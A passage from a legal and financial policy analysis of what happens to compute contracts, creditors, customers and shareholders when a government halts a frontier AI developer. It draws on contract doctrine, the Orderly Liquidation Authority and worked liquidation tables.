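
Anthropic's total commitments are larger still, at $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and that nearly everything not incurred by the end of 2030 will be incurred between 2031 and 2045. About half of the total is rent on leases that had not started by September 30. Some of the power and data center agreements run for 20 years and require payment even for unused capacity, according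 to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

Some of this money depends on conditions or comes with termination rights. Cape Fear Advisors put that portion at about $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its building.

OpenAI has no public filing because it submitted its IPO paperwork confidentially in June (Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), so AIStockWire relied on suppliers' filings and company announcements. Its figures imply that OpenAI has committed about $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $138 billion to Amazon, but none of its sources shows whether OpenAI can cancel these commitments. A July presentation to investors gave a larger figure of $856 billion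 (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), but that was a spending plan, which creates no debt. OpenAI had no borrowing in June (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*), so its main creditors would probably be computing suppliers.

A halt would not necessarily stop the payments. While a halted developer has money, its suppliers can insist that it keep paying, unless contract law excuses it. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It sold about $79 billion of new shares in November, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Together these would cover the first year's computing bill almost three times.

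### When a government order gets in the way

Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which suspends or ends the parties' duties after certain events outside their control. American courts tend to read these clauses narrowly, so a clause that lists wars and natural disasters might not cover a halt order. Many clauses also do not excuse a failure to pay.

If the contract has no suitable clause, a party can rely on two general rules. The first, impracticability, excuses a party from doing something that a new government order forbids. In Texas Co. v. Hogarth (1921), the British government requisitioned a ship after its owner had agreed to make a voyage. The U.S. Supreme Court excused the owner, who had not invited the requisition, because it was likely to last beyond the time planned for the voyage.

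That rule would do little to help a halted developer, because its main duty under a cloud contract is to pay, and a halt order does not make paying illegal. The developer would have to rely on frustration of purpose, which applies when a party can still perform but the contract has become pointless. In the classic example, an English case from 1903, a man had rented rooms in London to watch the coronation procession of Edward VII, but the king fell ill and the procession did not take place. The court excused the man from paying the rest of the rent.

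Courts rarely release a buyer from a contract when the buyer can still get some use from what it paid for. In 1941 a California car dealer took a five-year lease on a site for selling new cars. A few months later the federal government restricted new car sales because of the war. The landlord offered to lower the rent and let the dealer use the site for other business, but the dealer left. In Lloyd v. Murphy (1944), the California Supreme Court held that he still owed rent because the site remained valuable and wartime restrictions were foreseeable when he signed the lease.

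A developer with one banned model would be in much the same position as the car dealer. Cloud contracts generally let customers use the capacity as they like, so the developer could still lawfully buy it and use it for other models. If the order banned one training run, or even all training, the developer could still run existing models for customers. Frustration becomes a serious argument only if the order stops the developer from running or training anything. Even then, the provider could reply that the developer could let someone else use the capacity, if the contract allowed it.

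The developer would face three more obstacles:

- A court will not excuse a party that caused the problem. A developer that provoked the order by hiding test results would probably have to pay.
- The disruption must be serious in proportion to the contract. Losing a model for 18 days, as Anthropic did in June, would hardly frustrate a ten-year agreement.
- The parties must not have accepted the risk. AIStockWire traced $245 billion of commitments that Anthropic signed or amended after June, and a court would ask why those contracts did not deal with another suspension.

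Who bears the loss could also depend on who receives the order. If officials order the developer to stop running its models, the provider can still supply the machines and will expect payment. If they order the provider to switch the machines off, it cannot deliver the service, and the developer normally does not have to pay. Officials might choose between these orders for technical reasons without realizing that they were shifting billions of dollars in losses from one company to the other. A halt statute should make the financial result the same in both cases.

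### The provider's duty to limit its loss

If the developer stops paying without a legal excuse, the provider can claim damages, but not for losses it could reasonably have avoided. It must try to find another customer for the capacity and subtract what that customer pays from its claim.

A provider with plenty of idle machines can argue that it would have served a new customer anyway, so the new contract did not replace the old one. That argument would be plausible in a glut, for example after an industry-wide halt, but much less so while computing power is scarce.

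The provider could also keep the capacity ready for the developer and demand the minimum payment. When demand for natural gas fell in the 1980s, US pipeline companies had already promised to pay for gas whether or not they took it. Courts generally held that these payments were part of the agreed price, not damages, so the usual duty to limit losses did not apply. A cloud provider could make the same argument about a minimum payment. After a permanent halt, this would be wasteful because expensive chips would sit unused while their owner collected the full price. A halt statute should require the provider to offer the capacity to others once the order becomes final.

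### Omnia and contracts that a halt destroys

A provider that could not recover its loss from the developer might try to recover it from the government. The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923). During the First World War, Omnia had the right to buy a large quantity of steel plate from a steel company at less than market price. The government requisitioned the steel company's entire 1918 production, which made it unlawful for the company to supply Omnia. Omnia claimed that the government had taken its contract and owed it compensation.

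The Court accepted that a valuable contract is property and that the government must pay if it takes one. But it held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. The requisition had only frustrated the contract, and the law gives no remedy for losses that follow indirectly from lawful government action.

A cloud provider would have an even weaker claim than Omnia. The government took the steel Omnia had bought, whereas a halt order takes away only a customer and leaves the provider with all of its machines. The company that built fuel transporters for the Barnwell nuclear plant lost its case for much the same reason.

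The result changes if the government takes over the contract and uses it. In Brooks-Scanlon, decided a year after Omnia, a federal agency had requisitioned an unfinished ship and put itself in the buyer's place. It benefited from the buyer's payments and from a contract price far below the current price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the buyer's rights under the contract.

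If officials seized a developer and used its cheap, long-term cloud contract to run the government's own models, the developer could claim the value of that contract under Brooks-Scanlon. If they instead requisitioned the chips from the cloud provider, the government would have to pay the provider for them, but the developer that had reserved them would be in Omnia's position and would probably get nothing.

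Companies that have contracts with the government itself face a different problem. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the government had sold silk to a buyer but did not ship it promptly because another federal agency had placed an embargo on silk freight. The buyer lost the chance to resell the silk at a profit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government is not liable as a contracting party when its own "public and general acts" interfere with the contract.

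An order against a single developer would not be very general, but an industry-wide halt might be. Any contract in which the government guarantees a developer's lenders or suppliers should therefore state that the guarantee covers both kinds of order. The savings institutions in Winstar won partly because the government had agreed to bear the risk that the law would change.

### What a receiver could end or keep

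Ordinary contract law gives a halted developer few ways to end its contracts. A receiver with the powers in section 5390(c) of title 12 of the U.S. Code would have many more. Under the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA), the receiver can repudiate any contract or lease that it considers burdensome, if it decides that doing so will help wind up the company in an orderly way. Repudiation ends the contract and leaves the other side with a limited claim for damages.

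Under the OLA, the receiver must decide whether to end a contract within "a reasonable period of time", which has no fixed length. A Chapter 7 trustee normally has 60 days to decide whether to keep most contracts, and a contract is rejected if the trustee does nothing. The OLA's flexible deadline would suit a temporary halt, since a receiver might want to see whether officials will lift the order. But until the receiver decided, the provider could not confidently offer the capacity to anyone else.

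Damages for repudiation cover only "actual direct compensatory damages", which exclude lost profits and lost opportunities. For most contracts, the receiver measures damages as of the date of its appointment. If the halt order came first, the price of computing power might have fallen by then, which would increase the provider's claim.

The receiver may still need some computing power, for example to keep older models running. The provider's unpaid bills from before the takeover are ordinary unsecured claims. If the receiver accepts further service, it must pay for that service on the contract's terms. This payment is an administrative expense, which ranks ahead of other unsecured claims. The receiver can still repudiate the contract later.

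This rule could be very expensive if the contract has a minimum payment. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year, or roughly $4 billion over three months. If a receiver used a small fraction of the contracted capacity for three months, Google could argue that the contract entitled it to the full $4 billion. The receiver would reply that it owed only for "the services performed". A halt statute should adopt the receiver's reading, because otherwise the receiver might have to give up a service it needs.

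Just storing the model would not require a contract of this size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The main expense would be protecting the model from theft.

Subsection (c)(13) also gives the receiver time to decide. For 90 days after the takeover, the other party generally cannot end a contract, declare a default or demand early payment without the receiver's consent, even if the contract gives it that right. Without this bar, every supplier might leave on the first day, which would prevent the receiver from selling any part of the business as a working operation. The bar would not force a provider to do anything the halt order prohibits.

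Barring providers from ending their contracts for 90 days might not give the receiver of an AI company enough time. The receiver would have to find out which models it may lawfully run and then find a buyer, who might need the government's approval. A longer bar would be fair to providers only if they were paid regularly in the meantime.

### Why the name of the contract matters

The OLA has separate damages rules for services, leases and debts, and contracts for computing power can take any of these forms. A contract looks like a service if the provider chooses which machines to use and keeps them running, and like a lease if the customer controls particular chips or a particular building.

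The rule for leases is the harshest. If the failed company is the tenant and the receiver repudiates the lease, the owner can claim rent up to the date the repudiation takes effect or the date the receiver mails the notice, whichever is later. The owner gets no damages for the remaining years, even if the lease makes all the rent due at once after a default. The rule is not limited to land and buildings, so it would probably cover leased chips.

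The rule for debts is the most generous. A lender's damages are at least the amount it lent plus the interest that had built up by the date of the takeover.

Anthropic's arrangement with the chipmaker Broadcom shows how one transaction can fall under two rules. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic can pay the quarterly rent with notes (promises to pay later), up to a total of $42 billion. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash.

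Suppose Anthropic had paid $10 billion of rent with notes and the subsidiary owed another $30 billion over the rest of the lease. If both companies were in receivership under the OLA's rules, Broadcom could claim the $10 billion with interest, because the notes made it a debt, but could not claim any of the $30 billion of future rent. Suppliers would therefore want to turn rent into debt as early as possible.

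The receiver can repudiate only contracts to which the company in receivership is a party. If officials took over Anthropic but not its subsidiary, the receiver could not repudiate the subsidiary's lease. The OLA lets the FDIC take over a subsidiary as well, but only if the subsidiary is failing or close to it and the takeover meets other conditions. A halt statute would need a simpler way to bring subsidiaries that hold computing contracts into the receivership.

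A court might also decide that an equipment lease is really a secured loan. Under state commercial law, it is one if the customer cannot end it and it lasts for the rest of the equipment's useful life. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, which is about as long as some companies expect AI hardware to last. If a court treated such a lease as a loan, the supplier would have a debt secured on the chips instead of a worthless claim for future rent.

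The OLA has a separate rule for guarantees, which allows the FDIC to value them by how likely the guarantor is to have to pay and how much. Anthropic, for example, has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center company's power contract, according to Global Data Center Hub. Under this rule, a 20% chance of having to pay the full amount would make the claim worth $100 million.

### A $100 billion contract

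Suppose officials halt a developer that still owes $100 billion under a cloud contract. The provider can resell the capacity for $70 billion, so it loses $30 billion in revenue. Supplying the capacity costs the provider $80 billion, whoever the customer is. The original contract would have earned it a $20 billion profit, but the resale leaves it with a $10 billion loss.

The table shows what it could claim from the developer for the remaining years, in billions of dollars.

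| Legal treatment | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A court finds the contract frustrated | 0 | The developer no longer has to pay |
| Ordinary damages | 30 | The unpaid price less the resale price |
| OLA, as a service | 10 | The $30 billion loss less $20 billion of lost profit |
| OLA, as a lease | 0 | No claim for future rent |

The $10 billion figure is open to dispute. The provider could argue that the difference between the contract price and the resale price is a direct loss, and that Congress meant to exclude only more remote profits, such as those from other business the provider had hoped to win. If accepted, this argument would restore the full $30 billion. But Congress expressly allowed the reasonable cost of a replacement deal for certain financial contracts, such as swaps, but not for ordinary services, which suggests it intended a lower figure for other contracts.

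If the provider had instead lent the developer $100 billion to buy the chips, the developer would own them. If the loan were unsecured, the provider could claim the full $100 billion, and the receiver would sell the chips for the benefit of all the unsecured creditors. If the chips were collateral for the loan, the provider would collect the $70 billion from their sale and claim the other $30 billion, the same as under ordinary damages.

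The lease rule also seems to conflict with the OLA's no-worse-off guarantee. In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee who gave up a chip lease would leave the provider with an ordinary damages claim of $30 billion. If unsecured creditors received 30 cents on the dollar, the provider would get $9 billion. The guarantee makes that amount the minimum, but the lease rule gives the provider nothing. The receiver could answer that someone without a valid claim is not a creditor. No court has had to decide the question, but the provider seems to have the better argument, since the guarantee would mean little if the receiver could avoid it by first canceling the claim.

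Bankruptcy law has a compromise for building leases that would be worth copying. It limits a landlord's claim for future rent to the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the rent for the remaining term, up to three years' rent. If the $100 billion were rent on a data center, spread evenly over ten years, the cap would be $15 billion. A halt statute could apply one cap to every contract for computing power, whatever the parties call it. That would protect other creditors from enormous claims while still giving the provider some compensation, and it would remove most of the reason to disguise a lease as a loan.

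All these figures depend on the resale price. After an industry-wide halt, the provider might resell the capacity for only $35 billion. Its ordinary damages would then rise to $65 billion, but the lease rule would still give it nothing. Large providers could probably survive that loss, but some smaller ones could not. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the AI companies' commitments to Nscale, a young cloud company, at 3,133 times its annual revenue.

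After a halt at one developer, its contracted computing capacity might be worth more than the contract price. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026 and said it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If a rival would pay $120 billion for capacity priced at $100 billion under the contract, the contract is an asset worth $20 billion. The receiver should sell the contract, which the OLA would let it transfer without the provider's consent. The provider would lose nothing if the new customer could pay, but officials might block the transfer.

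### Customers of the halted model

The developer has also promised to supply its customers, most of whom have promised little in return. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A customer that pays each month for what it has used would have almost nothing to reclaim after a halt.

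Customers who pay in advance can lose more. Suppose a software company has paid $2 million for a year's access to a model and has used a quarter of it when officials ban the model. The company spends $1 million rebuilding its product around another model and loses $5 million in sales in the meantime.

The company should be able to reclaim the unused $1.5 million, because it paid for a service it will not receive. It would have trouble recovering anything else. The order makes it illegal for the developer to supply the model, which normally excuses the developer from paying damages unless it was at fault. Even if the developer was at fault, standard software contracts usually exclude lost sales and cap other damages, often at the amount the customer paid over the past year. The OLA's ban on claims for lost profits would also rule out the $5 million.

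If the developer fails, the $1.5 million becomes an unsecured claim. Bankruptcy law gives consumers some priority for their deposits, but the OLA's order of payment does not. Drafters who copied it would rank a family that had paid for a year's subscription equally with a bondholder. Restoring the priority would cost other creditors very little.

Customers who buy access through a large cloud provider may be better protected. Anthropic says all three of the largest clouds offer Claude. A customer that has prepaid the cloud provider for general credits can spend them on another company's model and may not need a refund.

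Some business customers have the opposite problem, because they have promised to keep buying. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, in exchange for lower prices. If officials banned its best model, Anthropic might offer an older one and demand the same minimum. Whether the customer has to accept depends on whether the contract promises a particular model or just access to whatever the developer sells. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, and a receiver would want to collect as much as possible from contracts like these. The customer should be free to leave if the remaining models cannot do the job it signed up for.

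A company that has built its product on a halted model might benefit more from extra time to switch than from a small claim in a receivership. If the danger allowed it, officials could let existing customers use the model for another 30 or 60 days under close monitoring, while barring new customers. Officials would still have to immediately shut down a model that was attacking other computers, but the receiver could at least return customers' data and any examples they had supplied to adapt the model, so that they could use this material to adapt a replacement.

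## A worked case of who receives what

Suppose officials permanently ban a frontier developer from training or running any model, and the company fails. The developer is invented and its figures are illustrative. Just before the order, its shares were worth $400 billion. It owes $75 billion:

- $20 billion to a lender with a claim on its chips
- $1 billion of priority wages
- $15 billion to noteholders, who have no collateral
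- $5 billion to suppliers
- $4 billion to customers who paid in advance
- $30 billion to a cloud provider, for the loss it makes when it resells the capacity the developer had promised to buy

The example leaves out the receiver's costs. Wages come first among the unsecured claims, and the rest share equally in whatever remains.

### Two liquidations, step by step

The table compares two Chapter 7 liquidations, one with the halt in force and one in which the business is still lawful. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

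| Step | Halt in force | Business lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sell for | 14 | 16 |
| Cash | 10 | 10 |
| Models and other assets sell for | 6 | 90 |
| **Total raised** | **30** | **116** |
| Lender takes the chip money | 14 | 16 |
| Staff receive priority wages | 1 | 1 |
| Left for unsecured claims | 15 | 99 |
| Unsecured claims, including the lender's shortfall | 60 | 58 |
| Share of each unsecured claim paid | 25% | 100% |
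| Left for shareholders | 0 | 41 |

With the halt in force, unsecured creditors share $15 billion against claims of $60 billion, which include the lender's $6 billion shortfall. If the business is lawful, the models bring in enough to repay all creditors, and the shareholders keep the surplus.

The $41 billion is slightly too high because it leaves out interest. Under the U.S. Code's *Distribution of Property of the Estate*, a Chapter 7 trustee pays creditors interest from the start of the case before returning any surplus to the company. At 4%, a year's interest on the $59 billion not covered by the chips would be about $2.4 billion, which would leave shareholders $38.6 billion. The rest of the example ignores interest.

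### What each guarantee would cost

If the guarantee uses market value, creditors are entitled to $75 billion and shareholders to $400 billion, because before the order investors expected the company to pay its debts in full.

Suppose the real wind-down raises $30 billion, the same as the imagined liquidation with the halt in force. The top-up bill is the sum of each claimant's gap:

top-up bill = total of (guaranteed amount − amount actually received), counting only claimants who fall short

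| Claimant | Claim | Halt in force | Business lawful | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip lender | 20 | 15.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noteholders | 15 | 3.75 | 15 | 15 |
| Suppliers | 5 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Customers | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Cloud provider | 30 | 7.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Shareholders | – | 0 | 41 | 400 |
| **Total guaranteed** | | **30** | **116** | **475** |
| Raised by the real wind-down | | 30 | 30 | 30 |
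| **Top-up bill** | | **0** | **86** | **445** |

Creditors receive $45 billion under both of the more generous baselines. The totals, $86 billion and $445 billion, differ only in what shareholders receive. If the guarantee covered only creditors, as the OLA's does, Congress would pay $45 billion whichever of these two baselines it chose, and half of that would go to the cloud provider.

Copying the OLA could also accidentally cancel a promise to shareholders. Section 5386 of the U.S. Code bars payments to shareholders until all other claims and the fund that finances the liquidation "are fully paid". If a similar fund paid the creditors their $45 billion, the shareholders would have to wait until the company repaid the fund, and they would never be paid if the company had nothing left.

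### How much one assumption can matter

The FDIC (2011) estimated what Lehman Brothers' creditors would have received if the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA) had existed in 2008. Lehman's parent company had $20 billion of equity and $15 billion of subordinated debt, which together would have absorbed the first $35 billion of losses. Potential buyers had identified $50 billion to $70 billion of doubtful assets. The FDIC assumed that these would lose $40 billion, leaving $5 billion of losses for other creditors. Those creditors were owed about $175 billion, so they would have recovered about 97 cents on the dollar.

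If the same assets had lost $70 billion, the recovery would have been 80 cents on the dollar. Lehman's creditors actually fared much worse. HousingWire's *FDIC claims Dodd Frank could have eased blow Lehman collapse* reported that the bankruptcy plan at the time offered an estimated 21 cents. Bond prices in 2013 implied a recovery of 39%, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog.

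Some of this gap may reflect value that a planned sale would have saved. But the FDIC was arguing for its new power, and its example counted losses only on assets that buyers had already questioned. A valuer working for the body that pays the top-up, or for the claimants, could easily make a similarly convenient choice.

### Removing the cloud provider's claim

The cloud provider holds half of the unsecured claims when the halt is in force. If the receiver treats its contract as a lease, the OLA's lease rule removes the $30 billion claim. The remaining creditors, who hold $30 billion of claims, then share $15 billion, so their recovery on those claims doubles to 50%.

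| Claimant | Cloud claim allowed | Cloud claim removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip lender | 15.5 | 17 |
| Staff | 1 | 1 |
| Noteholders | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Suppliers | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Customers | 1 | 2 |
| Cloud provider | 7.5 | 0 |

The lease rule seems to conflict with the no-worse-off guarantee, and that conflict could create a bill even under the cheapest baseline. If the provider won its $7.5 billion after the receiver had paid that money to the other creditors, someone would have to pay another $7.5 billion, even though the wind-down raised exactly as much as the imagined liquidation would have.

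If the comparison assumes a lawful business and also applies the lease rule, the other creditors are already due full payment, so the provider's $30 billion goes to shareholders instead. They would be guaranteed $71 billion, and the total bill would stay at $86 billion. If the guarantee covers only creditors, removing the provider's claim cuts the bill from $45 billion to $15 billion. Either shareholders or whoever pays the bill would therefore join the other creditors in calling the contract a lease.

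The provider would still collect some rent. eCFR's *Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2011), the FDIC's rules for these receiverships, counts rent as an administrative expense from the receiver's appointment until the receiver ends the lease. If the rent were $1 billion a month and the receiver took three months to end the lease, the provider would collect $3 billion before the other creditors received anything, reducing their recovery from 50% to 40%.

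The provider might also owe the developer money, because large clouds sell developers' models to their own customers. Suppose it owes $3 billion, half of the developer's $6 billion of other assets. The U.S. Code generally lets a creditor in an OLA receivership subtract such a debt from its claim, a right called setoff. The provider would keep the $3 billion and claim the remaining $27 billion. It would end up with about $8.7 billion instead of $7.5 billion, and the other unsecured creditors would recover 21% instead of 25%. But if the receiver disallows the provider's claim, the provider also loses the right to setoff. It would then have to pay the $3 billion and would receive nothing for its loss.

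A cancellation clause like the one in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX could reduce the hypothetical provider's claim even if the lease rule did not apply. If the clause limited the claim to $4 billion, unsecured creditors would recover 44%.

Real claims could be far larger than $30 billion. If suppliers lost 30% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments when they resold the capacity, their claims would be about $270 billion.

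### Lowering the value of the models

In the lawful liquidation, most of the money comes from the models, the asset whose price is hardest to estimate. The table varies only the proceeds from the models and other assets, in billions of dollars.

| Models and other assets sell for | Unsecured creditors recover | Shareholders receive | Bill if everyone is covered | Bill if only creditors are covered |
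|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100% | 41 | 86 | 45 |
| 60 | 100% | 11 | 56 | 45 |
| 49 | 100% | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 20 | 50% | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The company can repay all its debts if these assets bring in at least $49 billion. Above that price, creditors have no reason to care what a model is worth. Shareholders would argue for a high price, and whoever funds the guarantee would argue for a low one. Below $49 billion, the unsecured creditors would be the main party arguing for a high price, since shareholders would gain only if they could push the estimate back above that level.

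A guarantee that covers only creditors would therefore avoid much of the dispute. The valuer would only have to decide whether the models were worth enough to repay the debts, not whether they were worth $60 billion or $90 billion.

Rival developers would be the best witnesses because they are the most likely buyers. But they would have a reason to name a low price if the government charged the industry for the top-up payments. The valuer should therefore give more weight to offers that rivals made before the halt than to what they say afterward.

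The bill under a market-value guarantee would depend heavily on the date, but not on this imagined sale. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offering price in November. If the invented developer's shares rose that much in a day, from $400 billion to $536 billion, the bill would rise by $136 billion, which is more than the entire $86 billion bill under the lawful-liquidation baseline.

### Making the halt temporary

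Now suppose officials lift the order after a while. The developer earns nothing during the halt and spends $1 billion a month on staff, interest and other running costs, so its $10 billion of cash lasts ten months. For simplicity, assume its old debts and the resale value of its chips do not change.

If the halt lasts four months, the company survives with $6 billion and its creditors lose nothing. Its shares would probably fall, because rivals would have had time to catch up and customers may have left. If the shares fall to $360 billion, shareholders would receive $40 billion under a market-value guarantee. They would receive nothing under either Chapter 7 guarantee, because $360 billion is far more than they would have received in a liquidation.

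If the halt lasts a year, the money runs out two months before it ends. A receiver then sells the chips for $14 billion and the other assets for $6 billion. After the lender and staff take their priority payments, unsecured creditors share $5 billion, or about 8 cents on the dollar.

| Length of halt | Result | Bill: halt in force | Bill: business lawful | Bill: market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
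| 4 months | Company survives | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 12 months | Company fails after 10 months | 10 | 96 | 455 |

These bills assume that the statute values the company on the day of the order, when it still had its cash. If the valuation date were the day the receiver took over, the guarantee would not cover the missing $10 billion. Creditors would want the earlier date and a receiver appointed sooner, but shareholders would want to keep the company going as long as possible in case officials lifted the order.

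The uncertainty would do more harm than the length of the halt. If lenders knew that the developer could reopen in two months and would then be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, they would lend it $2 billion, but they might refuse if the order had no end date. Officials could prevent an unnecessary failure by stating when they would review the order and what the company had to do to have it lifted.

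Anthropic could wait much longer than the invented developer, which has only $10 billion of cash against $75 billion of claims. Anthropic has far more cash and, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

A receiver that sold everything during the halt might also give the buyer a windfall, because the banned weights could sell for almost nothing and be a lawful, valuable model two months later. The receiver should keep the weights until the order is final, or sell them on terms that give the creditors a share of any later gain.

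### Who would fight over what

The next table shows how much the bill changes if one figure rises by 10% and the guarantee covers shareholders as well as creditors. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Figure that rises by 10% | Bill: business lawful | Bill: market value | Who gains from a higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share value before the order | 0 | +40 | Shareholders |
| Lawful price of models and other assets | +9 | 0 | Shareholders |
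| Lawful price of chips | +1.6 | 0 | Shareholders |
| Cloud provider's loss | 0 | +3 | Cloud provider |
| Proceeds of the real wind-down | −3 | −3 | Whoever funds the guarantee |

If compensation is based on a lawful liquidation, a larger loss for the cloud provider does not change the total, because the increase comes out of the shareholders' surplus. Shareholders would therefore challenge the provider's claim. They would not challenge it if compensation were based on market value, because the guarantee would then pay both the provider and the shareholders in full.

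If the comparison leaves the halt in force, the creditors can only dispute each other's shares. One likely dispute is over the value of the chips. Under eCFR's *Determination of secured claims*, the receiver values collateral according to how it plans to use or dispose of it. If it sells the chips for $14 billion, that price sets their value. But if it keeps them to rent out, the lender might argue that they are worth $16 billion. If the lender won but the chips were worth only $14 billion, it would receive about $16.9 billion instead of $15.5 billion, and the other unsecured creditors' recovery would fall from 25% to about 22%.

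A guarantor may have more reason than the lender to argue about the chips' resale price. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a separate company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Those lenders could claim much of any shortfall from Broadcom, so Broadcom would care most about the price.

A dispute over whether wages have priority could cost staff a great deal but would hardly affect anyone else. The example's $1 billion of priority wages is generous, because bankruptcy law caps the priority at $17,150 per employee, and reaching $1 billion would take more than 58,000 employees. If none of the $1 billion had priority, staff would receive only about $260 million of it, and the other unsecured creditors would recover 26% of their claims instead of 25%.

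A generous guarantee also gives claimants less reason to care about the sale price. With no guarantee, an extra $3 billion from the wind-down would raise unsecured creditors' recovery from 25% to 30%, so they would watch the receiver closely. If the guarantee pays them in full, the extra $3 billion only reduces the top-up bill. Whoever pays that bill should therefore have the right to inspect the receiver's sales and object to a low price.

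## Who pays, and how industry assessments work

Topping up payments to the hypothetical developer's creditors and investors would cost $86 billion if the guarantee were based on a lawful liquidation, and $445 billion if it were based on market value. The developer has nothing left to pay with, so other companies, taxpayers or insurers must pay.

Under the OLA, the Treasury lends money to the FDIC. If the failed company's assets are not enough to repay the loan, the FDIC charges other large financial companies. Such a compulsory charge is called an industry assessment.

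### How the OLA raises money

The FDIC would start an OLA takeover with no savings to draw on. Congress created an Orderly Liquidation Fund in 2010, but the fund is empty. American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, an opinion article, blames lobbying by the big banks, which defeated proposals to make them pay premiums in advance. The money would instead come from four sources, in this order:

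1. a loan from the Treasury
2. the failed company's assets
3. creditors who received additional payments
4. other large financial companies

The U.S. Code requires the FDIC to pay a higher interest rate on the loan than companies pay on average for debt of a similar length.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum obligation limitation* sets two limits on FDIC borrowing. For the first 30 days, or until it has valued the company's assets, the FDIC can borrow up to 10% of the total assets in the company's latest accounts. After that, the limit is 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment, meaning what they would bring in an orderly sale. To use the second limit, the FDIC must agree with the Treasury on a plan showing how asset sales and assessments will repay the loan.

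These limits suit a company that is short of cash but still owns valuable assets. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* describes the loans as temporary support not designed to absorb losses. The loans would fit a halted developer poorly, because the halt destroys the assets that would normally back them.

The invented developer's assets raise only $30 billion under the halt, so the FDIC could borrow at most $27 billion, but topping up the creditors alone would take $45 billion. The limit also leaves out any asset the company cannot legally sell. If the halt order blocked the sale of the models and other assets, which bring in $6 billion of the $30 billion, the limit would fall to $21.6 billion. A halt statute would therefore need a borrowing limit based on the size of the guarantee. Taxpayers would then be lending with no assets behind the loan, relying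 entirely on later assessments for repayment.

### Whom the FDIC charges

If the assets are not enough to repay the loan, the FDIC first recovers money from creditors who received additional payments. Each owes the difference between what they received and what the liquidation proceeds alone would have given them. Payments needed to start or continue essential operations are exempt, but the exemption does not cover financing for third parties.

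In the earlier example of the failed company with $40 million, the suppliers received $20 million instead of the $8 million an equal split would have given them. The FDIC could recover the $12 million difference if it had favored them only to get a better price for the assets. But it paid them to keep supplying, so they would probably be exempt, and other financial companies would have to cover the $4 million owed to the bondholders. A cloud provider that stored a halted developer's model weights would probably be exempt for the same reason.

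The FDIC then charges bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) and other financial companies with at least $50 billion of assets, along with any nonbank company that the Federal Reserve supervises. Larger and riskier companies pay a higher rate. When it sets the rates, the FDIC must consider each company's debts, market share and funding sources, among other things. It must also consider how much the company benefited from the liquidation, and whether the company created risks in the previous ten years that contributed to the failure.

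The charges must repay each loan within 60 months. The FDIC can extend this period, with the Treasury Secretary's approval, to avoid serious harm to the financial system. Under section 5394 of the U.S. Code, "Taxpayers shall bear no losses" from the use of the OLA.

Nobody has ever paid one of these charges, and as of September 2023 the FDIC had not written the regulation needed to impose them. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2023) reports officials' explanation that the charges belonged to a later stage of a takeover. That excuse is weak, because a company cannot prepare for a charge without knowing the formula. The problem would be worse in AI, where a single halt might cost each of a few companies billions of dollars a year.

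### Objections to charging the industry

In 2016 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 34 to 22 to repeal the OLA. Its report, *To Repeal Title II of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform* (2016), objects that the FDIC could charge companies that had never done business with the failed one, and argues that these companies would pass the cost on to their customers.

The best reply to the first objection is that even a careful bank that never dealt with the failed company can benefit if a takeover stops a panic. The law also lets the FDIC charge more to companies that benefit more. This reply is less convincing for AI, because rivals would gain little from compensation paid to a halted developer's shareholders, except that a guarantee might make it cheaper for the whole industry to raise money. If the guarantee cut interest rates by one percentage point, a rival with $100 billion of debt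 would save $1 billion a year.

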